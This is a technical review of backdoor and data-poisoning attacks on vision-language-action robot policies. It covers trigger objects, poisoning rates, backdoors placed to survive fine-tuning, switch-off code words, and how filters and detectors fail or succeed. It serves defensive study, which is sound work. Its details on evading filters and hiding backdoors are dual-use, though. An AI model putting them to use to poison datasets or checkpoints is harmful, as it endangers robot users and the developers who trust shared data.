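Editing a release's statistics or code requires write access to its files. Someone without that access may still be able to plant a backdoor by adding altered demonstrations to a dataset that honest developers train on.

### How a policy learns a hidden rule

Training by imitation adjusts a policy's weights until its movements match the demonstrated ones as closely as possible on average. Suppose a dataset has 495 demonstrations of a robot arm putting a bowl on a plate, and five in which a blue cup is also on the table and the arm puts the cup on the plate instead. The instruction is the same in all 500. A policy that always reaches for the bowl matches only the 495, while one that reaches for the cup when it is present, and for the bowl otherwise, matches all 500, because the cup never appears in the ordinary demonstrations.

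Five of the 500 demonstrations are poisoned, a poisoning rate of 1%. Researchers judge such an attack by two rates. The clean success rate is the share of trials without the trigger in which the robot completes its task. The attack success rate measures how reliably the trigger produces the attacker's effect, and papers define that effect differently.

A few poisoned demonstrations don't always teach the rule well. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the weight changes that would reduce a policy's error on ordinary demonstrations with those that would reduce it on poisoned ones. The two conflicted 68% of the time in standard training, where ordinary demonstrations have more influence on the weights because there are far more of them.

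Shared robot datasets are vulnerable to poisoning because almost anyone can contribute and checking the contributions takes a long time. At 30 seconds per episode, one person would need about 420 hours to watch the roughly 50,600 episodes in *Lerobot Community Datasets v3*, not counting time to compare them with their instructions. Teams also reuse these collections, so a poisoned recording in a popular one can affect several base checkpoints.

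### What the attacker controls in each study

The studies' main results are hard to compare because their attackers have different kinds of access. In *BadVLA* (2025), the attacker controls the training. *ATAAT*, by Chen, Long and colleagues, varies the training method to suit the attacker's access and reports a targeted success rate above 80%. Neither result shows what someone could do by contributing data alone.

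The attackers in the table below control only demonstrations during training. Where a study covers several LIBERO suites, the figures are averages across them.

| Attack | Policy | Poisoning rate | Clean success (same policy without poisoning) | Attack success | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoBA | π0 | 10% | 94.9% (94.2%) | 97.0% | robot completes the attacker's task |
| GoBA | OpenVLA | 10% | 79.6% (76.5%) | 58.4% | robot completes the attacker's task |
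| SilentDrift | VLA-Adapter | 2% | 95.3% (96.6%) | 93.2% | relative fall in task success |
| SilentDrift | π0 | 2% | 92.4% (93.2%) | 92.7% | relative fall in task success |
| DropVLA | OpenVLA | 0.31% | 99.2% of the unpoisoned policy's rate | 98.7% | gripper opens within 0.05 seconds |

The attacker also has to make the trigger appear while the robot is working. In GoBA, the trigger is an object that someone puts on the table. In the simulated tests of SilentDrift and DropVLA, it is a red patch added to the camera image at a chosen moment, so the attacker would need access to the camera feed as well as the dataset. An attacker with that much access may have simpler ways to make the robot fail.

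### Physical objects as triggers

Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, tested GoBA in the LIBERO simulator. Human operators recorded demonstrations in which the arm ignored its instruction, picked up a box with a toxic warning label and put it on the right side of the work surface. The researchers added about five of these to the 50 ordinary demonstrations of each task.

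When the box was present, π0 almost always completed the attacker's task. OpenVLA did so in 58.4% of trials, and in another 37% it touched or picked up the box but didn't finish the task. Some other papers count any failure of the original task as a successful attack. By the definition used in BadVLA, the same OpenVLA results would give an attack success rate of 99.6%.

Lower poisoning rates made GoBA less reliable. In a separate test, the robot completed the attacker's task in 84.9% of trials at a 10% poisoning rate, 66.5% at 2% and 22.9% at 1%. Every task had one poisoned demonstration at the 2% rate, but only half the tasks had one at 1%, and the attack worked only in that half.

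As a trigger, a packet of cookies shrunk to 0.1% of its original volume worked about as well as the full-sized packet. But a policy trained with one size usually responded only to that size, so a tester who puts a similar object on the table could easily miss the backdoor.

### Small drifts and a forced drop

Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SilentDrift*, designed an attack on policies that output chunks of relative movements. The robot carries out each chunk without using new camera images to correct it, so errors add up. If δ₀ is the error in the first movement, δ₁ the error in the second and so on, the total displacement after K movements is

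δ₀ + δ₁ + … + δ₍K−1₎

An error of 1 mm per movement therefore becomes 5 cm after 50 movements, enough to miss a cup.

The researchers altered one demonstration per task, adding a small red dot to the images and a gradually growing offset to the recorded movements as the gripper approached the object. They measured attack success as the relative fall in task success when the trigger appears. For VLA-Adapter, task success fell from 95.3% without the trigger to about 6.5% with it, which gives the attack success rate of 93.2%.

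The SilentDrift paper claims that human reviewers would not notice the drift, but its evidence is a figure comparing a normal run with a triggered one. The paper gives the drift's magnitude as 0.3 m, twice the distance from the object at which it begins, and a movement that large could be quite visible. Its claim that automatic checks for jerky motion would miss the drift is also doubtful. Under the published formula, the offset starts smoothly but is largest at the end of the altered stretch, and then stops. A check for sudden changes in speed might detect that, unless the recording ends there.

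*DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), first released as TabVLA, describes an attack that makes the robot open its gripper while holding an object. The lowest poisoning rate tested was 0.31% of 432 episodes, which is one or two episodes. At that rate, the gripper opened in 98.7% of trials with the trigger, averaged over three training runs. The attack also worked on a different LIBERO suite, where the gripper opened in 96.3% of the trials that got far enough to test it.

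Forcing a single action seems to take fewer examples than substituting a whole task, but DropVLA depended heavily on where the trigger appeared. When the researchers moved the red patch from the corner of the image to the centre, the success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5% for the policy trained only on visual triggers. They also trained without image augmentation, the usual practice of randomly altering training images. A contributor can't control whether developers use augmentation, and the paper does not show how well the attack works with it.

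On a real Franka arm running a version of π0, the attack succeeded in only 20% of 200 trials, even with 4% of the data poisoned. The trigger was a blue cube that stayed in one place, but its position in the image changed as the robot moved, which may explain much of the drop.

Triggers in the instruction were unreliable at low poisoning rates. With 0.31% of episodes poisoned, a trigger word opened the gripper in 31% of trials on average, but the standard deviation across the three training runs was 53 percentage points. The attack probably worked in one run and almost never in the other two.

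### The starting pose as a trigger

A trigger doesn't have to be visible in the scene. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the position of the robot's joints at the start of a task as the trigger. Because their attacker has no access to the victim's model, they used a substitute model to search for a small change in the starting pose that a policy could still learn to recognise. They tested five policies, including SmolVLA, π0 and OpenVLA. On five real-world tasks with an SO-101 arm, they report attack success above 90%, where success means that the robot fails its task, and no effect on normal performance.

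To use this backdoor, someone has to set the arm to the trigger pose. Guo and colleagues imagine a maintenance technician who calibrates the robot. That is plausible in a factory, but the technician would also have to have poisoned the data or be working with whoever did. A remote contributor to a public dataset could only hope that the arm happened to start in the right pose.

A dataset's owner could use the same method legitimately, by adding a harmless trigger pose to the data and later testing whether someone else's policy had been trained on it.

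### An attacker who also controls fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues reached much higher success with 1% of demonstrations poisoned, but their attacker has full access to the model and carries out the fine-tuning. A malicious checkpoint publisher would have the same access, although few demonstrations are poisoned here.

The attacker first uses the model's internal calculations to adjust the trigger object's appearance, size and position so that the model responds strongly to it. The attacker then fine-tunes two separate sets of added weights, one on the ordinary demonstrations and the other on the poisoned ones, and merges both into the policy. Training the two sets separately reduces the conflict between the two kinds of demonstration, but it requires the attacker to know which demonstrations are poisoned and to treat them differently during training, which an outside contributor can't arrange.

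In the LIBERO-Spatial suite, the researchers replaced five of 500 demonstrations. OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA, completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of trials with the trigger present and its normal task in 95.2% of trials without it. The researchers compared their attack with GoBA and with BackdoorVLA, a targeted attack from *AttackVLA* (2025) that also adds a phrase to the instruction. The table shows averages across four LIBERO suites at 1% poisoning.

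| Policy | Clean success without poisoning | GoBA: clean / target success | BackdoorVLA: clean / target success | Sparse Poison: clean / target success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 69.1% / 7.7% | 68.4% / 10.6% | 72.2% / 75.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 81.5% / 17.2% | 81.3% / 16.8% | 93.2% / 79.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 89.8% / 13.3% | 85.9% / 17.9% | 91.1% / 78.3% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 89.4% / 13.9% | 90.6% / 16.6% | 93.2% / 80.3% |

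The new attack averaged 78.2% target success across the four policies, while GoBA averaged between 7.7% and 17.2%, depending on the policy. Part of the gap on OpenVLA-OFT may exist because, according to the paper's appendix, the new attack began with a policy that had already learned the tasks from clean data, while the other two began with OpenVLA's base weights. The success rates for unpoisoned policies come from other publications, whose test procedures may differ.

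Although GoBA had low target success at 1% poisoning, its trigger still made OpenVLA-OFT fail its original task in 79.5% of trials, compared with 5.8% for a clean policy shown the same object. On LIBERO-Spatial, the arm nearly always moved towards the trigger object but often failed to put it in the right place. An attacker who only wants to make the robot fail therefore needs much less control than one who wants it to carry out a particular task.

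Huang and colleagues also tested the two stages separately on LIBERO-Spatial. Target success was 20.4% with an ordinary trigger object and their special fine-tuning, and 68.8% with the adjusted trigger and a single set of added weights trained on all the demonstrations together. The second result is more worrying for shared datasets, because anyone can download a public base checkpoint and use it to design a trigger. However, it does not measure a contributor's chances of success, because the attacker designed the trigger for the exact policy under attack and the paper does not fully specify the training objective for this version.

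### Real-robot trials and attempts to remove the backdoor

Huang and colleagues trained one π0.5 policy for a real AgileX PiPER arm, using 200 ordinary demonstrations and two poisoned ones for each of four tasks. The trigger was an extra blue cup, which the attacker wanted the arm to put on a white plate. The arm did this in 46 of 80 trials (57.5%), with rates between 40% and 70% on individual tasks.

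The poisoned policy failed its instructed task in 72 of the 80 trials with the cup (90%). It also failed in 32 of 80 trials without the cup, so some of those 72 failures would have happened anyway. A policy trained only on clean data failed in 30 of 80, so the owner would have had little reason to suspect the poisoned policy from its performance without the cup.

The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor from OpenVLA-OFT in simulation by fine-tuning the policy on clean demonstrations, or by compressing or blurring the camera images before the policy received them.

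| Treatment | Clean success | Target success | Share of original target success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 86.4% | 100% |
| Clean fine-tuning, 1,000 steps | 94.6% | 77.4% | 89.6% |
| Clean fine-tuning, 5,000 steps | 90.2% | 73.4% | 85.0% |
| JPEG compression | 92.4% | 75.2% | 87.0% |
| Blur | 91.0% | 72.6% | 84.0% |

The backdoor kept 84.0–89.6% of its effect. Some of the decline probably came from general damage to the policy, because clean success fell too. The weak effect of image filtering is unsurprising, since filtering is unlikely to hide a whole cup. The fine-tuning result matters more to someone who downloads a policy, but it covers only one policy and one suite of tasks. Fine-tuning for a different robot or task might weaken the backdoor more. Other researchers designed an attack called INFUSE specifically to survive fine-tuning.

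### What an ordinary contributor could do

An ordinary contributor comes closest to the attacker's position in these experiments when someone trains only on that contributor's small public dataset. If the contributor poisoned one of 50 demonstrations, the poisoning rate is 2%, as in the SilentDrift tests. The contributor also chose the objects, camera position and instructions, so the poisoned demonstration can closely match the others.

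A contributor to a large pool has much less influence. The average dataset in *Lerobot Community Datasets v3* contains about 64 episodes, or 0.13% of the total. Someone who contributed one average dataset and poisoned every episode would still fall short of DropVLA's 0.31%. Reaching 1% would take about eight such datasets. The most prolific account supplied 57 datasets, or about 7% of the episodes if they were of average size. One very active contributor, or one person with several accounts, could therefore reach the rates in these studies.

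But none of these papers tests what happens when a small part of a large mixture of data from many contributors is poisoned. The researchers added or altered a few demonstrations in small datasets, then tested the policies in similar scenes. In a real mixture, the training team also decides how often to use each source, and the user may have a different robot, camera and room. DropVLA's attack failed when the trigger moved to the centre of the image, which suggests that such differences could matter a lot.

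It is unclear whether an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the data or just a certain number of examples. A 1% poisoning rate would mean 506 poisoned episodes in the community collection, compared with five in Huang and colleagues' simulated tests. A policy might learn the trigger more reliably from the larger number, or the variety of the other episodes might make the trigger harder to learn.

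Poisoning only some tasks does not necessarily confine the attack to those tasks either. GoBA worked only in tasks that had a poisoned demonstration, but Huang and colleagues poisoned demonstrations from five of the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks and their attack still reached 86.4% success across all ten. The current evidence justifies checking contributions, but it doesn't establish a poisoning rate below which a pooled dataset is safe.

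### Finding a poisoned contribution

A signature on a dataset can help trace poison to an account, but finding the poison means examining the demonstrations. Watching the videos should expose a GoBA demonstration, because the instruction mentions soup and a basket while the arm picks up a different object. However, if five of 500 demonstrations are poisoned, a reviewer who watches a random 50 has a 59% chance of missing all five.

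Video alone is less useful against SilentDrift and DropVLA. According to their papers, the researchers changed the recorded actions and added a patch to the images, but otherwise left the images unchanged. The video would still show the arm reaching the object or holding on to it while the recorded actions command something else. A program could look for this mismatch by comparing each recorded action with the movement that followed. LeRobot stores actions and joint positions as numbers, so nobody would need to watch the video. The check would miss GoBA, because its operators actually performed the movements they recorded.

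Automatic filters can also fail if they check for only one sign of poisoning. Zhou and colleagues tested filters that flag demonstrations ending in an unusual place. With suitable settings, the filters found every poisoned demonstration in which the arm put the object somewhere new. When the arm picked up the wrong object but put it in the usual place, nearly every setting missed all the poisoned demonstrations. The strictest setting caught some, but also flagged 42.6% of the unpoisoned ones. (The results table appears to swap its two error columns, because the reported accuracies fit only the opposite labels.) Using the usual place reduced target success only slightly, from 62.3% to 60.1%.

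To detect the State Backdoor attack, a reviewer could look for demonstrations that combine an unusual starting pose with a failed task. This would be easier in one laboratory's dataset than in a pooled one, where contributors' robot arms start in many different poses.

Developers could also retrain a policy without one contributor's data and compare the two versions. If they don't know the trigger, the comparison may reveal no difference, because both versions behave normally without it. Retraining is much more useful once someone has found a trigger. If one of the community collection's 235 contributors had planted the backdoor, developers could repeatedly leave out the data from half of the remaining suspects, retrain, and test whether the trigger still works. This would identify the contributor in about eight training runs. Several accounts working together would complicate the search.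 Developers would also have to start from a checkpoint that had never been trained on the suspect data, since a backdoor already in the starting weights could survive every run.

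## Experiments with backdoors in released base checkpoints

Someone who contributes poisoned demonstrations can't control how developers use them, but a checkpoint publisher runs the training, can confirm that the backdoor works before uploading the checkpoint, and can give the backdoored checkpoint a valid signature.

Two groups of researchers have built such attacks, BadVLA and INFUSE. The groups disagree about whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning, which matters because most laboratories fine-tune a base checkpoint before using it.

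### A backdoor in the image processing

In May 2025, *BadVLA* presented what appears to be the first backdoor designed for VLAs. The paper assumes that a customer pays an outside company to train a policy. The company controls the data, training objective and settings, but doesn't change the model's architecture or touch the customer's robot.

The attacker first trains only the model's image-processing part, so that adding the trigger to a scene greatly changes the internal values it produces. The attacker then freezes that part and trains the rest on ordinary demonstrations. When the trigger appears, the rest of the policy receives values unlike anything in its training, and the robot moves erratically rather than making a particular wrong movement it was taught. The arm often starts normally and gradually drifts off course, so an onlooker might not connect the failure with the trigger.

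The experiments used four versions of OpenVLA, one for each of four LIBERO suites. The triggers were a patch of pixels added to the camera image, a red mug and a red stick. The poisoned policies succeeded in 93.3–100% of trials without a trigger, about as often as unpoisoned ones, but in at most 5% with one. A patch covering 1% of the image worked less reliably than larger ones, but its position made little difference. On three simulated tasks with another VLA, SpatialVLA, success fell from 70% to zero.

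These tests were probably small, since the main LIBERO percentages are consistent with 60 trials per suite and those for SpatialVLA with only ten per task. Two other groups have since reproduced the basic effect. *AttackVLA* reports average failure rates of 98–100% on OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast, a variant of π0, with a pixel patch or a red mug as the trigger. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran OpenVLA with a BadVLA backdoor 2,000 times in the presence of the trigger, and it never completed its task.

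The BadVLA paper's comparison with ordinary data poisoning is less convincing. Data poisoning reduced clean success to zero on every suite, but the poisoned data paired the trigger with random movements. Later attacks such as GoBA poisoned only the data and kept clean success high, so the BadVLA result does not show that data poisoning cannot work on VLAs.

Fu and colleagues also put the BadVLA backdoor in a π0.5 policy on a real six-joint arm, with a purple wooden block as the trigger. They ran each task 30 times in each condition.

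| Task | Unpoisoned policy | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put strawberries in a bowl | 26 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Place and stack blocks | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

The trigger worked, but the poisoned policy was noticeably worse at the strawberry task when the trigger was absent. A customer with no unpoisoned policy for comparison might attribute the poor performance to the difficulty of the task.

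### What an attack success rate of 98.2% means

Both *BadVLA* and the INFUSE study calculate attack success as

min(1, (1 − T/T₀) × C/C₀)

T is the poisoned policy's success rate with the trigger present, and C is its success rate without it. T₀ and C₀ are the same two rates for an unpoisoned policy. The first factor is high if the trigger makes the robot fail. The second factor lowers the score if the poisoned policy is also worse without the trigger, which users might notice. The minimum caps the result at 100%.

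On LIBERO's suite of long tasks, the policy backdoored with the pixel-block trigger succeeded in 95.0% of trials without the trigger and in none with it. The unpoisoned policy succeeded in 96.7% of trials without the trigger. The formula gives (1 − 0/96.7) × 95.0/96.7 = 0.982, or 98.2%. If there were 60 trials, the 1.8-point shortfall from 100% comes from the backdoored policy failing one more trial without the trigger than the unpoisoned policy did.

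This score measures how often the robot fails, not how well the attacker controls it. A robot that freezes gets the same score as one that puts a cup where the attacker wants it. BadVLA describes its attack as untargeted and leaves targeted attacks to future work.

As in the experiments with poisoned demonstrations, controlling the robot is harder than making it fail. BackdoorVLA, the targeted attack in *AttackVLA*, made robots carry out a sequence of actions chosen by the attacker in 58.4% of simulated trials, averaged over three policies. On a real Franka arm, it succeeded in 50% of trials, and the poisoned policy completed its normal task only 60% of the time. *TrapVLA* (2026) describes an attack between these two extremes, in which a phrase in the instruction triggers a particular kind of failure that the attacker chose.

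The formula can also count general damage to the policy as attack success. In one of the INFUSE study's comparisons, a poisoned policy succeeded in 76.0% of trials without the trigger and 77.5% with it, so the trigger had no harmful effect. The formula still gives an attack success rate of 15.3%, because an unpoisoned policy succeeded in 96.6% of trials with the same object present. Low scores may therefore mean that the backdoor doesn't work.

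*AttackVLA* uses a simpler measure for BadVLA, the share of triggered trials in which the robot fails. The paper points out that this also counts failures that would have happened without an attack. An unpoisoned policy that normally succeeds 29% of the time would score about 71%.

### Why fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place

In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed INFUSE for an attacker who publishes a base checkpoint, has no further influence, and never sees the user's data. The user fine-tunes the checkpoint on clean demonstrations and runs the resulting policy.

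The researchers first measured how much each part of OpenVLA-OFT changes during ordinary fine-tuning, using four LIBERO suites and recordings from a real robot. On average, weights in the parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than weights in the parts that produce actions or read the robot's own state. They also compared each part's internal outputs before and after fine-tuning, because a small change in the weights can have a large effect.

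The difference makes sense if a base checkpoint can already recognise a cup and follow an instruction. Teaching it a new task then mostly means teaching it new movements, so the user's training barely changes the image and language parts. A backdoor in those parts is therefore more likely to survive.

Zhou and colleagues therefore trained the backdoor into those stable parts and froze the rest. They used demonstrations in which an everyday object, such as a blue mug, appeared alongside the wrong actions. To test their explanation, they also put the backdoor elsewhere in OpenVLA. After clean fine-tuning, average attack success was 95.3% with the backdoor in the stable parts, 42.2% with it spread across the whole model, and 10.8% with it in the parts that change most.

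### Results after clean fine-tuning

For the main tests, the researchers planted the backdoor using LIBERO-90, a collection of 90 simulated tasks, and then fine-tuned the policies as an ordinary user might. They fine-tuned OpenVLA and π0.5 for the four usual LIBERO suites, and SpatialVLA on Bridge, a separate robot dataset. They tested SpatialVLA in the SimplerEnv simulator. They also tested OpenVLA-OFT on a real Franka arm.

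The table gives averages across tasks or suites, all after clean fine-tuning.

| Policy and test | Unpoisoned: clean success | INFUSE: success without / with trigger | INFUSE: attack success | BadVLA: success without / with trigger | BadVLA: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 96.4% | 95.0% / 3.1% | 95.3% | 87.1% / 62.2% | 31.7% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 96.8% | 90.7% / 8.2% | 85.9% | 88.5% / 48.6% | 45.2% |
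| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | 42.7% | 40.8% / 0.7% | 91.7% | 41.3% / 21.9% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Franka arm | 29.3% | 28.3% / 5.3% | 79.8% | 28.0% / 19.0% | 36.6% |

INFUSE kept most of its effect in every test. It lowered normal performance by only 1.4 percentage points on OpenVLA. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that small, a user would need an unpoisoned version for comparison and roughly 3,300 trials of each policy. The drop on π0.5 was about six points, which is easier to detect.

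The real-robot result is weaker than the 79.8% suggests. The trigger clearly made performance worse, but the unpoisoned policy already failed most of the time, succeeding in only 18% of attempts to put an object in a box and 46% of attempts to knock one over. Unpoisoned success rates were also below 30% on three of the four SimplerEnv tasks.

The study also doesn't measure whether the robot still makes the attacker's chosen movement after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the action-producing parts most, so the robot might still fail, but not in the way the attacker trained it to. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, fine-tuning partly corrected the arm's path, which remained visibly abnormal.

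Fu and colleagues repeated the OpenVLA attack using the published INFUSE procedure, with 500 triggered trials in each of the four LIBERO suites. After clean fine-tuning, the robot completed none of these trials, while its success rates without the trigger were between 92.6% and 98.0%. This is good evidence that the original result was not a fluke. It doesn't show whether the attack would still work after very different fine-tuning, because Fu and colleagues followed the same procedure as the original study.

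### Attempts to remove the INFUSE backdoor

Zhou and colleagues tested three defences on the fine-tuned OpenVLA policies. One compresses the camera images before the policy receives them, and another adds random noise to them. The third, ΔW auditing, resets some of the model's components to remove suspicious changes. Fu and colleagues later repeated all three tests. The table shows averages at the strongest settings in the original study.

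| Defence | Zhou and colleagues: clean / attack success | Fu and colleagues: clean / attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% / 95.3% | 96.0% / 100% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 90.8% / 87.5% | 94.3% / 100% |
| Random noise | 91.5% / 91.5% | 93.5% / 100% |
| Resetting 20% of components | 93.2% / 90.4% | 94.4% / 60.1% |

The second group defined attack success as the relative drop in the same policy's success when the trigger appears, so small differences between the columns mean little. Neither image defence helped much, as in the earlier tests that used a cup as the trigger.

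The disagreement over resetting components is too large to be explained by the different measures. In the later study, the robot completed 77.2% of triggered trials on the Spatial suite after the reset, but only 1.0% on the Goal suite. Fu and colleagues chose the components whose weights had moved furthest from a clean base checkpoint. The original study may have chosen them differently, since its method is described only as selecting a fraction of them. Either way, a defence that works on one group of tasks and fails on another can't establish that a policy is safe.

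This defence also requires a clean base checkpoint. The official version of OpenVLA can serve as the reference if someone has modified a copy, but no clean version exists if the attacker published the original base checkpoint. Fu and colleagues also tried fine-pruning, which removes parts of a network that seem unnecessary, but the pruned INFUSE policy failed all 500 ordinary trials on the Spatial suite.

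If a clean parent checkpoint is available, comparing weights could reveal signs of tampering. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the action parts most, whereas INFUSE changes only the image and language parts, so a checkpoint with identical action weights but altered image weights would need an explanation. An attacker could hide this pattern by also training the action parts, so its absence would not show that a checkpoint is clean. Other detection methods use the policy's behaviour or internal values while it runs.

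### The dispute over BadVLA and fine-tuning

*BadVLA* had also tested fine-tuning and concluded that its backdoor survives it. The experiment retrained a poisoned policy from each LIBERO suite on each of the other three. Before retraining, the policies could not do the new tasks at all. Afterwards, clean success was between 70.0% and 100%, and attack success averaged 93% over the 12 combinations. All 12 attack success figures match what the formula gives if the robot never succeeded with the trigger present.

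Zhou and colleagues found almost the opposite. After they fine-tuned OpenVLA with a BadVLA backdoor, the robot completed 54.0–67.8% of triggered trials, depending on the suite.

The most likely explanation is that the researchers retrained different parts of the model. BadVLA's second stage already trains on clean demonstrations, but with the poisoned image part frozen, so it can't overwrite the backdoor. The paper does not specify whether that part also stayed frozen during retraining for the new suites. If it did, the result applies to a training company that still controls the process, or to a customer who follows the company's instructions. Zhou and colleagues argue that BadVLA depends on such influence over the user's fine-tuning, which their own test did not allow.

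The second test has weaknesses too. Zhou and colleagues were comparing BadVLA with their own attack, so they had less reason to optimize its performance. Their BadVLA policy succeeded in only 75.5% of clean trials on the Goal suite, compared with 95.5% for the unpoisoned policy. The original BadVLA policies lost about three to five points on that suite, so the later version may not have reproduced the attack faithfully.

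The INFUSE explanation also does not seem to fit BadVLA's results on OpenVLA. BadVLA places its backdoor in the layer that passes image information to the language model. Zhou and colleagues list that layer among the parts that barely change, so by their reasoning the backdoor should have survived. BadVLA may be more fragile because it works only if unfamiliar internal values disrupt the rest of the policy, and further training could make the policy less sensitive to them. INFUSE also trains the language part to respond to the trigger. Neither study tests this explanation.

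The BadVLA result therefore shows that a backdoor can survive some retraining for new tasks, but not that it survives everything a user might do to the checkpoint. In the INFUSE tests, clean fine-tuning removed most of one backdoor's effect but left another almost intact. Even the weakened BadVLA backdoor reduced OpenVLA's average success from 87.1% to 62.2%. In Huang and colleagues' poisoned-demonstration experiments, described earlier, most of the backdoor's effect also remained after clean fine-tuning. A laboratory should not rely on its own fine-tuning to remove backdoors from a checkpoint it doesn't trust.

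### Who could publish a hostile checkpoint

An attacker can modify an existing open model, as Zhou and colleagues did, rather than build a base checkpoint from scratch. Anyone with the skill and computing power to fine-tune OpenVLA could attempt this. Getting other people to use the result is harder. Most laboratories can download the official version, so an unknown publisher has to offer something extra, such as support for a new robot arm. In the listing mentioned earlier, even the LIBERO fine-tunes from OpenVLA's own developers had far fewer downloads than the base checkpoint.

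A backdoored checkpoint from a major laboratory would reach many more robots. But an insider would have to plant the backdoor without colleagues noticing, or an intruder would have to change the weights before the laboratory signed them. An outsider could also impersonate the laboratory, though checking the account or signer would expose the impersonation.

The training company in the BadVLA scenario has no trouble getting its checkpoint adopted, because the customer has already paid for it. It also receives the customer's demonstrations, so it knows which robot, objects and tasks to expect. No other copy of the finished policy exists for comparison. But the company is easy to identify if something goes wrong, and it could lose its business. A customer who keeps the demonstrations can also pay someone else to train a second policy and compare how the two behave.

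The choice of trigger also limits what the attacker can do. A common object, such as a blue mug, could set off a backdoor in a laboratory the attacker has never visited, but the attacker couldn't choose when or where. Users might also discover the pattern by accident, especially if many people ran the same checkpoint. They are less likely to discover it if the trigger is a rare object, but then someone has to put that object in front of the robot.

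Choosing a known publisher reduces the risk because a laboratory with a public reputation has more to lose than an anonymous account, and several people may have reviewed its training. But an insider could still add a backdoor, or the laboratory could unknowingly train on poisoned data.

The benefit also applies only to the files the known publisher released. A stranger who fine-tunes a trustworthy base checkpoint and uploads the result could have planted a backdoor during that training. A laboratory with its own demonstrations can avoid this risk by downloading the base checkpoint from its original developers and doing the fine-tuning itself.

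## Experiments on detecting a backdoor after download

Many people will still run policies that someone else fine-tuned. They have the files and a robot, but usually no training data, no unpoisoned copy and no idea what a trigger might look like. The obvious check is to run the policy many times and watch for strange behaviour.

### What a series of clean test runs can show

Suppose a trigger appears by chance in a fraction p of test scenes and always makes the robot misbehave visibly. The probability that n independent trials all miss it is

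(1 − p)ⁿ

If the trigger appears in one scene in 1,000, there is about a 61% chance that 500 trials will miss it (0.999⁵⁰⁰). Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 trials, or 50 hours of robot time at one minute each. A robot that later performs 1,000 tasks a day in similar scenes would encounter the trigger about once a day.

If the trigger never appears in the test room, no number of trials will reveal the backdoor. After 500 trials without an incident, a laboratory can be 95% confident that the policy misbehaves in fewer than about 0.6% of scenes like the ones it tested, but this bound doesn't cover a scene that an attacker arranges on purpose.

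The formula also overestimates the chance of detecting a backdoor. Trials in one room share the same table, camera and objects, so 500 runs with 20 objects test only 20 objects. The trigger may also not work every time. In the DropVLA experiments, it worked in 20% of trials on a real arm. At that rate, 500 trials would miss a trigger that appears in one in 1,000 trials about 90% of the time. The tester also has to recognise the misbehaviour. Huang and colleagues' poisoned policy failed 32 of 80 real-robot trials without any trigger, so one more failure would be hard to notice.

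Testers are more likely to find a backdoor if they try unfamiliar objects, odd wording and unusual starting poses. This works best if a single object or phrase is enough to activate it.

### Backdoors that an instruction can switch off

Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, built triggers from several parts. They poisoned 20% of the demonstrations in two public datasets from SO-100 arms, one for sorting cubes and one for putting a toy brick in a box, then fine-tuned SmolVLA on both datasets. All three of their attacks change the policy's reading of the robot's joint positions, as in the State Backdoor experiments. Two also add a noise pattern to the camera image.

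Two of the attacks also need a code word in the instruction. A different code word switches the backdoor off, even if the other parts of the trigger are present. To teach this, the researchers paired the first word with wrong actions in half of the poisoned demonstrations and the second word with the original actions in the other half.

| Attack | What activates it | Attack success: sorting / brick | Success with the switch-off word |
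|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-modal | joint reading and image pattern | 79% / 43% | no such word |
| Self-suppressing | joint reading and code word | 67% / 66% | 0% / 0% |
| Multi-trigger | joint reading, image pattern and code word | 71% / 63% | 0% / 0% |

The multi-trigger attack never activated when part of its trigger was missing, although the image-only test used a weakened pattern. If each of the trigger's three parts appeared by chance in one scene in 100, independently of the others, all three would appear together in one scene in a million, so 500 trials would almost certainly not include the full trigger. The cross-modal attack was less selective, and on the brick task an incomplete trigger activated it about as often as the full one.

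When the joint reading was also altered, replacing the code word with another unfamiliar word in the same brackets still activated the self-suppressing backdoor in 10–48% of cases. Ordinary phrases with the same meaning never activated it. A tester could therefore find such a backdoor without guessing the exact code word, but would still need the right joint reading.

These success rates come mostly from 100 recorded frames, not from robots attempting tasks. An attack counted as successful if the first predicted movement was close enough to the attacker's chosen one. The rates depend heavily on the threshold for "close enough". For the self-suppressing attack on the sorting task, a stricter threshold lowered success from 67% to 44%, and a looser one raised it to 83%.

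The paper's claim of perfect clean-task performance is also misleading. It means that the poisoned policies never produced the attacker's movement on frames without a trigger. They completed 83–91% of ordinary episodes.

It is unclear how an attacker would use these triggers on a real robot. Syeda and Elmahallawy describe the joint trigger as a pose that someone could set, plus a small offset, but in their tests they supplied the altered reading at every step, regardless of where the arm was. They added the noise pattern directly to the camera frames. An attacker who can do both while the robot is running already controls its inputs. The paper's demonstration on a physical arm was scripted and did not use a poisoned policy.

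### What the detectors measured

The researchers tried four detectors on their poisoned policies. The table shows the results for the two attacks with a switch-off word.

| Detector | What it measures | SmolVLA, SO-100 data | OpenVLA, four LIBERO suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | whether predictions vary unusually little when random images are laid over the camera frame | missed both | missed both |
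| Repetition test | whether the same triggered input produces the attacker's movement again | detected both | detected both on three suites |
| Action distribution shift | how far the whole set of movements predicted with the trigger differs from the set predicted without it | detected both | missed both |
| Isolation Forest | whether a single predicted movement looks unusual beside 100 normal ones | flagged 1–18% of triggered inputs | flagged 7–15% |

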